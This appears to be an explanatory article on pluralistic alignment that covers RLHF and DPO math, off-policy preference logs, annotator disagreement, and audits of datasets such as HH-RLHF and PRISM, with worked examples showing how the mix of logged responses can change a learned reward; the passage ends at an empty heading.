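# Pluralistic alignment with preference data collected from other models

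## Preference data, the models that produce it, and disagreement between people

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of AI alignment research that tries to make language models serve people who hold different values and want different answers. Much of it relies on preference data, or records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers use these records to train and compare language models, but the responses often came from a model other than the one they are training. This matters most when the people who judged the responses disagree, because the data then mixes their views about responses that none of them selected for comparison.

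### From one person's choice to a trained model

In this field, a policy is a model's probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The usual way to shape a policy with human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuned model then produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked the responses, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its responses earned high reward. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned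 the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

A ranking of responses can be split into preference pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A person picks the first, which adds an entry $(x, y_w, y_l)$ to the dataset, consisting of the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. In the standard format, the entry does not identify the person. The model that wrote the two responses is called the logging policy.

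To turn such entries into a score, almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for each prompt and response, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. These chances depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

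The logistic shape follows from an assumption about error. In Zeng and colleagues' derivation, a person perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the formula above. This derivation assumes that everyone has the same $r$, so two people who choose differently do so only because their disturbances differed.

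Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The loss is small when the model scores winners well above losers. The training objective for the policy $\pi$ is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

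Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally the model after the imitation step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety.

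Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the objective above,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and since Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the policy implies for a response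 $y$ to the prompt $x$. The loss has the same shape as the reward model's, with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The DPO gradient raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. DPO never samples from the policy during training, so its only information about people comes from the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$.

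### Whose responses are in the log

Reinforcement learning has long distinguished the policy that an algorithm is learning from the policy that gathers the data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the first the target policy and the second the behavior policy, which is also known as the logging policy. For language models, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls learning on-policy when the responses come from the current model and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including people, stronger models and older versions of the same model. Whether learning is online or offline depends separately on whether the dataset keeps growing during training. If a team samples responses from its model once, has people judge them, and then trains on that fixed set, the data is offline, but it starts out on-policy and becomes less so with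 every update.

Suppose a team wants to train model B using a log of preference judgments on pairs of responses from model A. When asked "Should I quit my job to start a business?", A lists risks 90% of the time and encourages the user 10% of the time. B lists risks 30% of the time, encourages the user 20% of the time, and in the remaining 50% of cases asks how much the user has saved. Every pair in the log is off-policy for B. The log includes comparisons between listing risks and encouraging the user, but in proportions that don't suit B. It contains no judgments about asking how much the user has saved, which is what B does half the time. Importance weights can't correct for this, because they divide a response's probability under B by its probability under A, and A never asks about savings, so the divisor is zero.

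Real gaps are usually less extreme. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared the probabilities that models gave to their own responses and to the logged ones. Models gave their own responses higher probability 84.3% to 96.5% of the time, depending on the model. Sampling explains some of this advantage, since a model tends to produce responses to which it gives high probability, but the figures show that logged responses seldom resemble what the target policy would produce.

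The main reason to use logs is to save money. Fresh judgments require a person or an automated judge inside the training loop, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) names computing and annotation costs as the main drawback of fully online methods. A log already exists, so training can start the same day. A shared log also makes methods comparable. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO and PPO from the same starting model on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries and PPO about 57%, and this difference could not have come from the preference data.

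Those comparisons were off-policy, because another group had collected them on summaries from a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose responses came from a large language model that they could not identify. Since they had no access to that model, they fine-tuned a stand-in reference model on the winning responses. This narrows the mismatch but doesn't remove it, because the original model also produced the losing responses.

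### What a split vote means

People who judge the same pair of responses often disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two labelers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on those they had discussed. So much of the disagreement in that task probably came from oversights or different readings of the instructions, although discussion can also persuade people to agree.

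The errors do not appear to come from a few careless people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers in the PluriHarms dataset varied within a theme, compared with random answering. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied by degree, with no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove. In the earlier summarization research, dropping the workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model.

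Heterogeneous preferences are stable differences between people that would remain however carefully they answered. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, but the poorer students who want to read about the grant are not making a mistake.

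Can the data tell error from difference? With one anonymous, forced choice per person, it can't. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for any pair on which the vote is not unanimous, and their simplest case is an even split. At least three quite different populations produce it:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would decline to choose, if allowed |
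| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with fixed, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie, and the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An ordinary preference dataset contains only the first column. The three populations generate identical data, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar result by constructing a case where data from annotators with different rewards is statistically the same as data from annotators who are indifferent.

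The other columns show what would help. Score a choice of one response as $+1$ and of the other as $-1$, and let $\tau$ be the variance, across people, of each person's average score. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\mathrm{diff}} - D_{\mathrm{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the chance that two different people disagree and $D_{\mathrm{same}}$ the chance that one person's two answers disagree. Suppose half the population prefers the first response 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then $D_{\mathrm{diff}} = 0.5$, $D_{\mathrm{same}} = 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and $\tau = 0.64$, most of the way to the maximum of 1. Repeated questions thus measure the lasting part of the disagreement, and an option to abstain separates wavering from ties. The formula does assume that a person's second answer is independent of the first once their stable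 views are fixed. Someone who remembers what they said last time and repeats it will look more settled than they are. Saravanan and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data.

### Three things a pluralistic model could do

If the disagreement is real, there is still a choice about how the model should handle it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines the three standard terms for the options. All three can be illustrated with the prompt "Should my city ban cars from its centre?" Suppose a poll of residents finds that 55% support a ban, 35% oppose it, and 10% support a ban that exempts deliveries and disabled drivers.

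Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers to a prompt $x$, and an Overton-pluralistic model presents all of them. In this example, a single reply would lay out the case for the ban, the case against it, and the version with exemptions. Someone has to decide which answers belong in the window, and choosing badly produces false balance.

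A steerable model takes a perspective $a$ along with the prompt and gives a response that faithfully reflects it. For example, it argues against the ban when asked to answer as a shopkeeper who lives on passing trade, and for the ban when asked to put clean air first. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as a form of steerability in which the perspective is the individual user. Broad perspectives risk stereotyping people, since shopkeepers, for instance, do not all think alike.

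Distributional pluralism requires a model to be as likely to give each answer as a named population is. If the model is asked the question in a hundred fresh conversations, about 55 replies should favour the ban, 35 should oppose it and 10 should propose the exemptions. A researcher simulating a survey needs this behaviour, but it suits an adviser poorly, because each user sees only one of the answers and harmful opinions appear as often as people hold them. Distributional pluralism can also conflict with the Overton goal, because a model that gives the same balanced overview every time does not match the poll.

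The roadmap reports measurements only for distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with people's answers, before and after alignment, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. The distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after alignment for Llama 2 (13B) and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma (7B). For GPT-3, the distance on a personality questionnaire fell from 0.60 to 0.44, though it is unclear whether one of the two GPT-3 models tested is an aligned version of the other. These are old models, and their alignment mixed imitation with preference training, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the narrowing came from fitting a single reward.

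### Merged people and missing responses

The arithmetic of a single reward does show how this could happen. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that 80% of users always prefer a response that leaves out the grant and 20% always prefer one that mentions it. Bradley-Terry fits a reward gap of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ in favour of leaving it out, the same gap it would fit if every user had a mild 80/20 leaning. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy favours the first by odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 1$ that is 4 to 1, which happens to match the split among users. At $\beta = 0.1$, a value within the range that Rafailov and colleagues tried, it is about a million to 1, and the poorer students almost never hear of the grant. The first problem is therefore that a single reward merges people with different preferences, because it doesn't depend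 on who the user is. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the user $u$ as a third input, writing the reward as $r(x, y, u)$.

Restoring $u$ does not solve the second problem, which is that the log limits what anyone can know about any of these people. If the logging policy never mentioned the Pell Grant, no student could choose a response that did, and we would learn no more about such responses by fitting a separate reward for each student than by fitting a shared one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes this in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data spans the responses a policy might give. When good responses are missing from a fixed dataset, training gets no gradient signal about them. A reward model will still return a number for such a response, but that number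 is extrapolated from the logged responses, and no judgment in the data can confirm or correct it. When people disagree, the selection of logged responses can even change how the fitted reward ranks those same responses.

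## Auditing a logged preference dataset

The holder of a log should find out how the responses and judgments got there before fitting anything to it. The labels alone won't reveal this. As Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, some of the judgments behind a label enter through the annotators' instructions, the tie-breaking rules and the way someone combined the votes. An audit therefore starts from the documentation, with six questions:

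1. Who or what wrote each response? For a model, this includes the version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and any filter between the model and the annotator.
2. Did anyone save the probability of each response, and if not, can you recompute it?
3. Who judged the responses?
4. Does the log link judgments by the same person?
5. How many people judged the same responses to the same prompt?
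6. What instructions did they have, and what happened when they saw a tie?

The second question matters because importance weights need the probability of each response under the logging policy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response $y$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y\mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

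where $q$ is the distribution that the sampler drew from. Anyone who has the model's weights can run a logged response through it and multiply these numbers. But $q$ can differ from the model's own distribution. Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.03, and the sampler uses a top-p setting of 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. It keeps the first two and rescales them to about 0.65 and 0.35. The other two now have probability zero, so no response that needs them could enter the log. Someone who recomputes probabilities without the sampling settings gets the wrong weights and also misses this gap in coverage.

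### HH-RLHF

The responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, usually called HH-RLHF, came from several unidentified models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes three tranches of data, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters. The first came from the team's initial models. The second came from rejection sampling, in which a model writes several candidates and annotators see the ones that an early preference model scores highest. The third came from models in the middle of reinforcement learning, which the team updated about weekly.

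Rejection sampling changes the logging policy. If a model with distribution $\pi$ writes $k$ candidates and the filter keeps the best, the probability that a particular response $y$ gets through is

$$F(y)^k - \big(F(y) - \pi(y)\big)^k,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that the model writes a response scoring no higher than $y$, assuming that no two responses score the same. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are cautious, and the early preference model scores all of them below the bold ones. With four candidates, the survivor is cautious only $0.5^4$, or about 6%, of the time. If the early preference model learned from pooled judgments, it may have removed a minority's favourite kind of response before any later annotator could choose it.

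Second-hand descriptions of the dataset can miss these tranches. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives 42,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness, all from one model. *RLTHF* (2025) counts 161,000 training pairs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), puts the helpful portion at around 73% of the data, which would be nearly 120,000 of those pairs. The 44,000 figure therefore probably leaves out about 75,000 helpfulness comparisons, most likely from the later tranches.

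According to Bai and colleagues, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. If the same share holds for the 161,000 public pairs, these workers supplied an average of more than 6,000 each. The public data doesn't identify who labeled each pair, so nobody can check whether one person's habits dominate a topic.

Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In the harmlessness conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two responses, so the public data labels the other response "chosen". Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these chosen responses and found that only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and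 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A reward model fitted to these pairs mostly learns which of two poor responses is less bad, and it has few good refusals to learn from.

### PRISM

PRISM includes most of the information missing from HH-RLHF. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. They linked every rating to a pseudonymous ID, a demographic profile and a survey of the rater's values. They asked each participant to hold six conversations on topics the participant chose, two about their values and two about something controversial.

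For the opening turn, the software drew four models at random from a pool of 21 and showed the participant a response from each. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. Participants got no guidelines on what made a response good. If a model failed or took longer than 30 seconds, the software dropped it, so some models appear less often than others.

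Kirk and colleagues publish PRISM's sampling settings, so an auditor can recompute response probabilities for the nine open-access models. An auditor can't do this for the 12 commercial models, because their weights are private and their providers may have added their own instructions. Every model had a system prompt requesting about 50 words, so we can learn little from PRISM about who prefers long answers.

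Participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same thing. Some did ask similar questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed within such clusters. But the models answered each participant separately, so these people were also rating different texts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset designed to have many people judge the same responses. It has more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least 10 people judged.

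### Taste and exposure in PRISM's later turns

After the opening turn, the model with the highest score continues the conversation, and the software breaks ties at random. In each later turn, that model writes two responses and the participant rates both. PRISM has 8,011 conversations and 27,172 turns, so about 70% of its turns come after the opening one.

In the opening turn, everyone faces the same logging policy. Ignoring dropped models, it is the average of the 21 models' distributions:

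$$\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{21}\sum_{m=1}^{21} \pi_m(y\mid x).$$

In later turns it depends on the participant $u$. If $h$ is the conversation so far and $m(u)$ the model that $u$ rated highest, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y\mid h, u) = \pi_{m(u)}(y\mid h).$$

Averages over the later turns are biased because participants' earlier preferences determine which models they go on to rate. Suppose 60% of participants would rate model A at 80 and model B at 40, while the other 40% would rate A at 30 and B at 90. Across all participants, both models average 60. But if both appear in every opening turn, only the first group goes on to rate A and only the second goes on to rate B. The later turns then give A an average of 80 and B an average of 90, which overstates both and makes B appear better than A. In PRISM, average scores rise after the opening turn, and the two responses in a pair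 get closer scores.

Groups with the same taste can also appear to differ because they saw different responses. For example, everyone's ideal answer might be 60 words long, while model A writes answers of 80 to 100 words and model B writes answers of 20 to 40. If people pick a model for its tone and then choose between pairs of its responses in later turns, those who picked A will keep choosing the shorter response and those who picked B the longer, so the data will seem to show two groups with opposite tastes in length.

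The opening turns don't have this problem, so they are the better basis for comparing models or groups of people. The later turns can still show which of a model's responses are preferred by people who like that model. People with similar tastes also end up with different models partly by chance, because a participant's favourite among all 21 models is missing from 17 in 21 opening turns (81%). This variation helps a little, but an analyst can use it only by modelling how people's opening ratings determined what they saw next.

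### Product reviews

In a product-review log, the product is the prompt and customers' reviews are the responses. The log records how many readers marked each review as helpful. There are no sampling settings to recover, and nobody knows the probability that a customer would write a particular review. An analyst can estimate this probability by fitting a language model to the reviews, but any error in the estimate carries over into the importance weights.

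The totals also mix approval with exposure. If 10,000 people saw a review and 120 marked it as helpful, it did worse per reader than a review with 30 votes from 1,000 readers. Sites that list popular reviews first make this worse. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which ranks Reddit comments by their votes, partly corrects for exposure. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the dataset counts one comment as preferred to another only if the first has more votes and has not been visible for longer. This guards against a bias towards older comments, but not against differences in position on the page.

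Even with perfect exposure data, vote totals don't show which readers agree with each other. Suppose 100 readers see two reviews, and each review gets 60 votes. The same 60 people may have liked both, or as few as 20 may have, with 40 others liking only the first and 40 only the second. The totals are the same in both cases, but in the second, most readers belong to one of two groups with different preferences.

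| Use | HH-RLHF | PRISM, opening turns | PRISM, later turns | Product reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit one average reward | Yes, but mostly for about 20 workers | Yes, for short answers | Only for models people already liked | Roughly, with a correction for exposure |
| Compare groups of people | No | Yes | Only after separating taste from exposure | No |
| Learn one person's preferences | No | A little, from about five conversations each | A little, within one model's responses | No |
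| Tell error from lasting difference | No, one anonymous label per pair | No, no repeated judgments | No, no repeated judgments | No |
| Compute importance weights | No, the models are private | For 9 of 21 models | For the same 9, given the participant's choice | Only from estimated probabilities |

### What the instructions leave to the annotator

Suppose someone has a headache, and one response suggests an aspirin while the other suggests seeing a doctor. An annotator who wants the model to be helpful and also to refer people to experts has to decide which matters more. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude alignment discretion. To measure it, they take a list of principles and score each one $+1$ if the first response follows it better, $-1$ if the second does, and $0$ if neither clearly does. Every pair then falls into one of three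 classes:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each response.
- Indifference: every principle scores 0.

They applied this to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, using GPT-4o to judge pairs against each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Annotators have even more freedom in cases of indifference than in conflicts, because no principle on the list can explain their choice.

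Where there was consensus, the human label contradicted it in 28.9% of cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which seems too strong. A consensus can rest on a single principle out of 21, and the annotator may have cared about something not on the list. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. When GPT-4o chose between the responses in HH-RLHF, it contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

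For each pair of conflicting principles, they calculated how often the human label agreed with one over the other. On HH-RLHF, the labels usually favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and usually went against helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle won every time. This ranking describes the annotators as a group and may not match the views of any one of them. For example, a principle may win half of its conflicts because some annotators favor it and others oppose it.

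Reward models learn these priorities. Two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF ordered only 14.3% and 20.5% of the pairs of principles differently from the human labels. Auditing the labels therefore also roughly predicts which principles a reward model trained on them will favour.

### Why annotators disagree

Dataset creators sometimes remove annotator disagreement before release. The original release of HelpSteer2, which had three to five annotators per pair, left out pairs with high disagreement and included only combined labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored those pairs and released the individual judgments for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39%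 of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

The share of pairs on which annotators disagree depends on how many annotators judge each pair. If each annotator independently picked the more popular response 80% of the time, two annotators would disagree on 32% of pairs and four would disagree on 59%, with no change in anyone's preferences. An auditor should adjust for the number of annotators before comparing these shares between datasets.

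Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
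| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Errors account for a minority of the disagreements in the table, and length is the most common cause in both datasets. This is evidence against the usual practice at the time, which was to treat a dissenting label as noise and keep the majority's choice. The table also suggests that the remedy depends on the cause. If a prompt has several readings, a clarifying question might resolve the disagreement, whereas people who want different amounts of detail need different answers.

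The evidence that these are lasting preferences is weaker. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators for their reasons or show them the same pair again. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An annotator who chose the longer response one day might choose the shorter one a week later. Ruling this out would take repeated judgments of the kind Saravanan and colleagues later proposed.

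## Why the choice of logged responses can change the learned reward

An audit shows how often each kind of response appears in a log. If everyone had the same preferences, these frequencies would affect only the precision of the learned reward. Responses that people rarely judged would get noisier rewards, and more data would fix this. When people disagree, the frequencies can also change the reward that the fit converges to, and even which response gets the highest reward. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this dependence on the log.

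### One population, two rankings

Suppose a model can answer a question briefly (A), at medium length (B) or at great length (C). Of its users, 60% like short answers and rank A over B over C. The other 40% want some detail and rank B over C over A. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, A beats C in 60% of theirs, and B always beats C.

No Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce all three numbers. If A beats B and C equally often, B and C must have the same reward, which implies an even split between them, yet everyone prefers B to C. The fit therefore has to compromise. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives one condition per response: its predicted wins must equal its actual wins, added up over the comparisons it took part in. With all three pairs equally common, the conditions for A and B are

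$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2,$$
$$\sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B - r_C) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4.$$

The condition for C follows from these two, because the wins in three pairs always add up to 3. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so we can set $r_A = 0$. The solution is then $r_B \approx 0.305$ and $r_C \approx -1.241$, which puts B ahead of A. To check, the first line gives $0.424 + 0.776 = 1.2$ and the second gives $0.576 + 0.824 = 1.4$.

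Now suppose that 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, and each of the other pairs supplies 5%. The conditions become

$$0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05\,\sigma(r_A - r_C) = 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.57,$$
$$0.9\,\sigma(r_B - r_A) + 0.05\,\sigma(r_B - r_C) = 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 1.0 = 0.41.$$

The solution is $r_B \approx -0.353$ and $r_C \approx -1.572$, so A is now ahead of B by about 0.35. Nobody's preferences have changed.

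| | True share | Fit with equal pairs | Fit with 90/5/5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 60% | 42% | 59% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% | 77% |

The second fit gets the common pair almost right and does worse on the two rare ones. If the two rare pairs stay equal in frequency, the ranking flips when comparisons between A and B make up exactly half the data, which is the point where A and B have the same number of wins.

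A logging policy can easily produce either mix. If it draws two responses independently, with probability 18/37 each for A and B and 1/37 for C, the pairs of different responses split exactly 90/5/5. More generally, if it writes A and B equally often, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of its responses, and A wins when C makes up less. The learned reward therefore favors medium-length answers if the logging model is long-winded and short answers if it is terse.

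Training then magnifies the difference. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, training on the first reward produces a policy that favours B by about 21 to 1, while training on the second produces one that favours A by about 34 to 1.

### Why the frequencies matter

The general reason is visible in a decomposition by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For a single prompt, let $w_{yy'}$ be the share of comparisons that are between $y$ and $y'$, and $p_{yy'}$ the share of people who prefer $y$ in that pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

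$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \text{constant} + \sum_{\{y,y'\}} w_{yy'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{yy'} \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big),$$

where each KL term compares two coin flips, one with the true probability and one with the fitted probability. People's preferences determine the $p$'s, while the logging policy and the pairing rule determine the $w$'s. If some reward brings every KL term to zero, it is optimal whatever the weights are. If none does, the weights decide which errors are cheap.

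*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the learned reward can depend on the policy that produced the logged responses. The theorem assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from a logging policy $\pi$, and $r^\pi$ is the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward with unlimited data. If $r^\pi$ predicts the wrong preference probability for some pair $y, y'$, then there is another policy $\pi'$ whose data would give a different reward gap between $y$ and $y'$. This $\pi'$ can produce exactly the same responses as $\pi$, but in different proportions.

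Their proof uses the same matching condition as the example. Write $P(y \succ \pi)$ for the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi$. At the optimum, for every response $y$ that $\pi$ can write,

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\, P(y \succ z) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, \sigma\big(r^\pi(y) - r^\pi(z)\big).$$

The left side is $P(y \succ \pi)$ and the right side is the fitted model's prediction of it. Individual predictions can be wrong as long as the errors for each $y$ cancel. If we halve the probability of every response except $y'$ and give the freed probability to $y'$, the error on the pair $y, y'$ gets more weight, so the errors no longer cancel and the old reward is no longer optimal.

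This argument shows only that the gap between $y$ and *some* response changes, but the theorem's claim about $y'$ specifically is also true. To show this, we can choose a $\pi'$ that divides nearly all of its probability between $y$ and $y'$. Under the matching condition, almost nothing can then cancel an error on that pair, so the fit has to predict the pair's split almost correctly, as the 90/5/5 fit does for A and B. The original fit got that split wrong, so the gap between $y$ and $y'$ changes.

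The theorem needs at least three responses, because with only two, a single reward gap can match any split in preferences. It can apply even when nobody is inconsistent or has unusual preferences, because averaging the preferences of several people who each follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly generally doesn't produce another Bradley-Terry model. The model can also fail for reasons other than disagreement. According to Pukdee and colleagues, it is suspect when someone has made the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two responses are then not independent.

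Munos and colleagues point out a consequence for teams that alternate between training and collecting data. In the first fit above, with equal pairs and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy produces B about 95% of the time, A nearly 5% and C almost never. If the team now collects judgments on this policy's own responses, nearly all the informative pairs compare A with B, and 60% of people prefer A. The new fit puts A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, so the team starts training the policy away from B, which it had just trained it towards. Using on-policy data does not prevent this, since the second round's data was on-policy.

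### When everyone shares one reward

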